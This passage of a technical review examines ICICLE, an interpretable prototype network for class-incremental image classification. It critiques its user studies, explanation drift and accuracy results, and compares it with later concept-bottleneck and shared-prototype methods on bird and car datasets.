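In a harder task, participants saw four candidate predictions for one photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. On images that the model had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, a saliency method applied to a black box after training. Guessing would give 25%. On images the model got wrong, Grad-CAM users succeeded only 26.4% of the time, and ProtoPNet was not tested on such images. The result suggests that built-in explanations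 are not automatically more useful to people, though they may still be closer to the model's computation.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how alike each prototype and image region looked. The ratings showed no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's own scores (rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, p-values of 0.49 and 0.12). Both p-values are what ten data points would give, and with so few points the test could easily miss even a moderate positive correlation.

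*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people are unreliable when they rate vague concepts on a fine-grained scale, and that HIVE hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, unlike the model's own procedure. The first objection applies mainly to the similarity ratings, but the second also applies to the four-way choice, since participants lacked information that a real user of ProtoPNet would have. Kim and colleagues simplified the display after pilot studies and acknowledge that their set-up is far from real use by domain experts.

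*Birds look like cars* (2025) describes an attack on projection, the stage that ties each prototype to a crop from a training image. An attacker with full access to the model substitutes unrelated images at this stage to make the prototypes uninformative. ICICLE has a milder version of this problem even without an attacker, because training on later tasks can break the match between a prototype and its crop. Showing users the crop also requires storing at least part of an old image.

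*Beyond Patches* (2025) evaluates prototype networks by their faithfulness when parts of the image are covered. In its own network, adding one clustering loss raised accuracy on a set of car photographs from 84.2% to 86.1% and more than doubled the faithfulness score, so accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) cites existing consistency and stability scores that concern the meaning of prototypes. Calculating such scores after every task would usefully complement IoU.

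### Preserving a mistake

A method that keeps explanations stable will also keep the bad ones. Elisha and colleagues generalize their objection to the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues. They argue that when a stored saliency map already highlights the background, each later task reinforces the error. They call this a "self-referential drift loop" and say it affects any scheme whose targets come from saliency maps that depend on the model's own state.

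They do not mention ICICLE, so applying the argument to it is an inference, but a natural one. A copy of the model computes the similarities that ICICLE uses as targets. If a cardinal prototype responds to branches when ICICLE makes the copy, the penalty will preserve that response to the best-matching branch in each new photograph. ICICLE also renews the copy before every task, so an error introduced during task 2 becomes part of the target for task 3. The method of Ebrahimi and colleagues at least keeps the map it first stored for each image.

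ICICLE has the advantage that a user could inspect its prototypes after the first task and remove those that show branches or sky before the penalty starts protecting them. Inspection would not reveal whether a prototype relies on compression artefacts or on evidence from outside the highlighted box.

Elisha and colleagues propose a remedy that takes its targets from outside the model. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, such as "curved beak", and a segmentation model, SAM 3, locates them in the images. Training then rewards the classifier for relying on those regions. On the 200 birds, the resulting saliency maps matched outlines of the birds with a mean IoU of 58.8%, compared with 52.6% for the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues. Elisha and colleagues concede that some of this improvement is by design, because their method trains the maps to fall on the bird.

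A more informative comparison keeps the concept regions but takes the target values inside them from the model's own stored maps. Accuracy on the birds then falls from 83.7% to 80.1%. This supports using independent targets, although the variant also differs from the full method in other ways. The loop remains mostly hypothetical because the experiments do not follow individual mistakes through a sequence of tasks.

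The remedy would also change the problem that ICICLE set out to solve, because its standard version keeps 1,000 old images and takes its concept labels from outside models. Another version uses a dataset's existing part annotations instead. A variant that stores no images still reached 80.9% on the birds, which suggests that much of the performance comes from the outside concepts. The standard version also still relies on stored saliency maps to stabilise the background, and Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that misleading background cues already in those maps are weakened but not fully removed.

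## Classification accuracy and comparisons with later methods

Stable explanations are useful only for species that the model can still recognise, so Rymarczyk and colleagues measured accuracy. They split the 200 bird species into 4, 10 or 20 tasks and averaged the accuracy across all tasks after the last one. In the table below, EWC and the frozen network use the same kind of prototype network as ICICLE. FeTrIL and PASS are black-box methods that also store no images.

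| Method | Task-aware, 4 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | Task-agnostic, 4 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICICLE | 0.654 | 0.602 | 0.497 | 0.350 | 0.185 | 0.099 |
| Frozen network | 0.560 | 0.531 | 0.452 | 0.309 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| EWC | 0.445 | 0.288 | 0.188 | 0.213 | 0.095 | 0.046 |
| FeTrIL | 0.750 | 0.607 | 0.407 | 0.375 | 0.199 | 0.127 |
| PASS | 0.775 | 0.647 | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.233 | 0.139 |

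ICICLE scores higher than every other method tested on the same kind of prototype network. Its lead over EWC is large, but some of its leads over the frozen network are within the margin of error. With four tasks, ICICLE's task-agnostic score is 0.041 higher than the frozen network's, with a reported error of ±0.053. With 20 tasks, its task-aware score is 0.045 higher, with an error of ±0.099. Its task-agnostic lead over the frozen network is much clearer with ten tasks.

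The frozen network also does better on the oldest species. After four tasks, it recognised 57.0% of the first group when choosing among all 200 species, compared with ICICLE's 23.3%, but at most 25.8% of any later group. Rymarczyk and colleagues write that ICICLE is more accurate on the first task than all the other approaches, which holds only for methods that keep training the backbone. (They describe the frozen feature extractor as "not trained at all", but its high accuracy on the first group suggests that they trained it on that group before freezing it.)

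More tasks should make the task-aware test easier, because each task contains fewer species. Random guessing would score 0.02 with four tasks and 0.10 with twenty. Between four and twenty tasks, the accuracy of a network trained on all the tasks together rises from 0.858 to 0.935, while ICICLE's falls from 0.654 to 0.497.

The paper uses this jointly trained network as an upper bound, but its task-agnostic accuracy falls suspiciously as the number of tasks grows, from 0.499 to 0.196 and then 0.148. If the network trains on all 200 species together, dividing them into more groups should hardly matter. Sacha and colleagues reached 76.4% with an ordinary ProtoPNet and the same backbone, and both FeTrIL and PASS exceed the supposed bound at ten tasks. One possible cause is the training schedule, which allows fewer epochs when there are more tasks. ICICLE's ten-task score of 0.185 is therefore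 probably much further below the achievable accuracy than it is below the reported bound of 0.196.

PASS scores higher than ICICLE in all six columns, by 0.021 to 0.121. ICICLE's interpretability does not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also defend against forgetting differently. Rymarczyk and colleagues did not build a prototype version of PASS, which would have required adding self-supervised training.

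The other tests gave similar rankings. On 196 car models split into 4, 7 and 14 tasks, ICICLE scored 0.654, 0.645 and 0.583 task-aware, and 0.335, 0.203 and 0.116 task-agnostic. The frozen network came second in the task-aware tests. With TesNet as the base network and four bird tasks, ICICLE scored 0.362 task-agnostic, and the next best method, EWC, scored 0.272.

### Species that the model never predicts

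ICICLE can lose its oldest classes completely, which the average accuracies do not show. In one ten-task run without the recency correction, the model's accuracy on the first 20 species was 92.0% immediately after it learned them. When it had to choose among all the species learned so far, that accuracy fell to 1.0% after the second task, with 40 species, and to zero after the third. At the end of the run, task-agnostic accuracy was 0.0% for each of the first four groups of 20 species.

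Given the group an image came from, the same model still identified 24.4% to 46.2% of the images in those four groups, compared with 5% for guessing, so some of what the old prototypes had learned was still usable. A prototype can keep its heat map in the right place even if the model never predicts its species because some newer species always has a higher total.

Mean accuracy over all ten groups was 0.171 in this run, compared with the published three-run mean of 0.185 with the correction. The correction probably raised accuracy on older species and lowered it on newer ones, with little overall gain, as it did with four tasks.

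### Keeping ten images per species

Rymarczyk and colleagues also compared ICICLE with GDumb, a deliberately simple method that saves a few images of each class and trains a network on only those. With four tasks, GDumb's task-aware accuracy was 20.3%, 34.2% and 57.6% for 3, 5 and 10 saved images per species, respectively. Its task-agnostic accuracy was 13.0%, 26.7% and 48.8%.

The authors write that ICICLE did better than GDumb except in the task-aware test with ten images. In their results, however, ICICLE scored higher in that test (65.4% to 57.6%) and lower in the task-agnostic one (35.0% to 48.8%). Swapping the two sets of GDumb scores would not make the claim correct, so the authors most likely wrote "task-aware" where they meant "task-agnostic".

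The corrected result is less favorable to ICICLE, because task-agnostic accuracy is the relevant measure when no one can tell the model which group a bird belongs to. GDumb is more accurate if it can store ten photographs per species, about a third of the training set. The comparison does not affect the case for ICICLE where storing images is forbidden.

### A shared pool of prototypes

Like ICICLE, *CIP-Net* (Di Valerio, Proietti and colleagues, 2025) stores no images, but it replaces ICICLE's separate prototypes for each class with one pool that all classes share. Each prototype in this pool is a channel of the backbone's final feature map. A softmax normalizes the values across channels at each location, and a prototype's presence score is its channel's highest value anywhere in the image. Each class has its own non-negative weights on these scores, so one wing prototype can count towards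 several species.

For each new task, CIP-Net first trains the backbone without class labels, using two altered versions of each image that should activate the same prototypes. A penalty discourages changes to prototypes that earlier classes used often. The network then learns weights for the new classes while the old classes' weights stay fixed. To reduce the bias towards recent classes, it divides the score and weight vectors by their lengths, so that larger weights alone cannot give a new class the highest score.

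On the birds, CIP-Net reached task-aware accuracies of 0.772, 0.846 and 0.847 for 4, 10 and 20 tasks, and task-agnostic accuracies of 0.469, 0.358 and 0.180. These are well above ICICLE's scores, but Di Valerio and colleagues copied the latter from the 2023 paper and gave their own method a newer backbone, ConvNeXt-tiny. Their supplement includes a four-task check with ICICLE's backbone:

| Method and backbone | Task-aware accuracy | Task-agnostic accuracy |
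| --- | --- | --- |
| ICICLE, ResNet-34 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| CIP-Net, ResNet-34 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| CIP-Net, ConvNeXt-tiny | 0.77 | 0.47 |

With the same backbone, CIP-Net's lead shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02 on both measures. This contradicts Di Valerio and colleagues' claim that their improvement comes mainly from reduced forgetting and not from the backbone. The comparison may be slightly unfair to CIP-Net because it reused settings chosen for ConvNeXt-tiny. They did not repeat the check for 10 or 20 tasks, where CIP-Net's published lead in task-aware accuracy is largest.

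The evidence on drift is also hard to compare. Di Valerio and colleagues plot the average change in prototype activations since the first task and since the previous one, and report that activations stay mostly stable. They give no IoU and no curve for ICICLE, and an average activation can stay constant while the highlighted region moves. Their examples include one protected prototype that drifted, a case they call rare. They also acknowledge that often-used prototypes may represent common backgrounds such as sky or sea.

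CIP-Net has no projection step, so displaying a prototype means searching training images for the patches that activate it most. For task-agnostic explanations, Di Valerio and colleagues searched the full training set, which a user who had deleted the old images could not do.

ICICLE's memory use grows with the number of classes, although Di Valerio and colleagues' main criticism is that it grows with the number of tasks. ICICLE needs 2,000 prototypes for the 200 bird classes whether they arrive in 4 tasks or 20. Di Valerio and colleagues estimate that these prototypes take about a million parameters, assuming 512 numbers per prototype. The ICICLE experiments used 256 for birds, which halves the total to 512,000.

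ICICLE's prototypes have about 2.4% as many parameters as ResNet-34, which has roughly 21 million. CIP-Net instead uses ConvNeXt-tiny, which has about 28 million, so changing the backbone adds more than ten times as many parameters as removing the prototypes saves. The criticism would be stronger for datasets with very many classes. With 10,000 classes, ICICLE's prototypes would need about 26 million parameters, more than the backbone itself. CIP-Net would also grow, because every class needs its own weights, but more slowly.

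### Named concepts and a mismatched metric

CI-CBM, by Javadi and colleagues, explains its decisions with named concepts instead of image parts. A language model lists concepts for each new class, and a vision-language model scores how well each training image matches each concept. CI-CBM learns to predict these scores from the features of a frozen backbone, and a final layer with few non-zero weights turns the predicted scores into class scores.

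To keep old classes in play without their images, CI-CBM stores the mean feature vector of each class. When new classes arrive, it finds the new class with the most similar mean and shifts that class's features:

synthetic old feature = new feature − new class mean + old class mean

Suppose the features had only two dimensions, with mean (2, 5) for a new warbler and (3, 1) for an old one. A photograph of the new warbler with features (2.3, 4.6) would yield a synthetic feature of (3.3, 0.6) for the old one. CI-CBM calculates concept scores for these synthetic features and trains the final layer on them together with the scores from real features. This step comes from FeTrIL.

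The synthetic features account for nearly all of its resistance to forgetting. On CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday images in 100 classes, accuracy over ten tasks was 26.2% with no protection, 26.3% with only a penalty for changing old concepts, 68.2% with only the synthetic features, and 68.8% with both. Without synthetic examples, training lowers the old classes' scores, and ICICLE's cross-entropy may do the same.

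Javadi and colleagues compare CI-CBM's 62.2% on the four-task bird test with ICICLE's 35.0%. Both papers call this measure "average incremental accuracy", but they calculate it differently. ICICLE's figure is the mean accuracy across the four groups after the last task. CI-CBM's figure is the average of the model's accuracy after each task, including the first, before any forgetting can occur.

Rymarczyk and colleagues published the accuracy after each task for one run without the recency correction. On CI-CBM's metric, that run gives

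(0.806 + 0.418 + 0.404 + 0.349) / 4 = 0.494

The gap between ICICLE and CI-CBM falls from 27 points to about 13. For ten tasks, the same calculation raises ICICLE's accuracy from 18.5% to 30.9%, compared with 65.3% for CI-CBM. CI-CBM is still clearly more accurate, and its backbone doesn't explain the lead, since it used the smaller ResNet-18 and gained less than a point with ResNet-34. But the mismatch inflates its advantage over ICICLE, and therefore also the 36% average gain over earlier interpretable methods that Javadi and colleagues report in their abstract.

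An independent test supports this recalculation. *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ICICLE on the every-task metric with five random class orders. On the birds, ICICLE scored 44.4%, 30.8% and 21.5% for 4, 10 and 20 tasks. The ten-task result nearly matches the 30.9% calculated above, but the four-task result is five points below 49.4%. The paper does not specify ICICLE's backbone, so the cause of that difference is unclear.

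ICICLE was also tested outside the fine-grained collections it was designed for. On ImageNet, it scored 21.3% with five tasks, compared with 32.7% for CI-CBM.

### Whether classes should share concepts

Agrawal and colleagues object to ICICLE's separate concepts for each class because real classes share features. For example, cats and golden retrievers both have four legs, and a model that has learned this from cats should be able to reuse it for retrievers. ICICLE cannot represent a feature as shared between species.

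ICICLE partly answers the objection by initialising new prototypes near old ones, which lets the model use what it learned about one bird's wings when it learns another's. But each new prototype then trains as a separate vector and adds only to its own species' score. A user sees two wing prototypes with no indication that they represent the same feature. The model also doesn't use features it discovers later to recognise old species.

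Agrawal and colleagues' method, MuCIL, feeds image features and the text of all known concepts into one transformer network. New concepts lengthen the input without adding parameters. After ten bird tasks, MuCIL reached 76.1% accuracy without being told which task each image came from, compared with ICICLE's published 18.5%. Both figures are averages after the last task, so the metrics match here.

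The conditions differed because MuCIL kept 500 old images and used pretrained vision and language encoders and human-annotated concepts. Agrawal and colleagues caution that the methods are fundamentally different. They also tested concept bottleneck models with 500 stored images, and these scored at most 42%, so the stored images cannot explain the whole gap.

### Frozen encoders and concepts from language

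Several later methods avoid drift from a changing backbone by freezing it and taking their concepts from language. Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Language Guided Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Continual Learning*, used CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained to match pictures with captions. Their method, CLG-CBM, also creates synthetic features for old classes, but uses the class names to find the new class most similar to each old one.

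Yu and colleagues write that ICICLE "substantially limits the plasticity of the model", meaning its ability to learn new classes. ICICLE's own results only weakly support this. After four bird tasks, its task-aware accuracy on the newest group was 0.723, compared with 0.759 for plain fine-tuning. ICICLE's larger problem is distinguishing old species from new ones.

Freezing alone does not solve that problem, since the frozen prototype network scored only 0.309. CI-CBM and CLG-CBM also train the final layer to separate old classes from new ones. The quality of the frozen encoder also matters a great deal. With ten bird tasks, CI-CBM rose from 65.3% to 88.0% when Javadi and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. CLG-CBM scored 85.4%, and SAFE, the best black-box method in their comparison, scored 91.1%. Javadi and colleagues concede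 that strong pretraining blurs the purpose of incremental learning, because the encoder may already represent much of what the model is supposed to learn. ICICLE's ImageNet pretraining raises the same concern to a lesser degree.

Ji and colleagues propose RetroCBM to address a gap in CI-CBM. Suppose a model learns about ducks, deletes the photographs, and gets the concept "webbed feet" only when it later learns about geese. CI-CBM can use the new concept to score ducks, but it has no duck photographs from which to learn what webbed feet look like.

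RetroCBM keeps statistics that make this possible. The vision-language model scores a concept by multiplying an image embedding u by the phrase's text embedding e. If z is the image's feature vector from the frozen backbone, then

mean of z(uᵀe) = (mean of zuᵀ) e

RetroCBM stores the mean on the right before deleting the images. When a new phrase arrives, multiplying this mean by the phrase's embedding gives the same result as scoring every old photograph. Together with a similar average of the features, this is enough to fit the concept predictor as if all the images were still available. When Ji and colleagues compared the two approaches, the largest difference was about 10⁻¹².

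Their bird results, on the every-task metric, were:

| Method | 4 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICICLE | 44.4% | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| MuCIL (500 stored images) | 66.2% | 65.0% | 62.3% |
| CI-CBM | 67.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| RetroCBM | 72.4% | 74.2% | 75.0% |

ICICLE's accuracy halves as the number of tasks rises from 4 to 20, while the accuracy of CI-CBM and RetroCBM holds steady or improves. This is the strongest evidence that the newer methods handle long task sequences better, since all the methods were tested on the same class orders.

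Ji and colleagues also report that RetroCBM needs only about 2 MiB of learned parameters after ten tasks, less than ICICLE. ICICLE's 2,000 prototypes alone would take about 2 MiB at four bytes per number, so the difference presumably comes from counting ICICLE's backbone, which is trained, while RetroCBM's is not.

Named concepts are easier to read than prototypes, but the names can be wrong. Ji and colleagues checked newly introduced colour concepts against human labels. Among birds of the same species, RetroCBM's scores ranked a bird with the colour above one without it only 53.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one example, a high score for "yellow crown" helped the model correctly identify a Prothonotary Warbler, but an even higher score on a photograph of a Hooded Warbler wrongly pushed the model towards the same answer.
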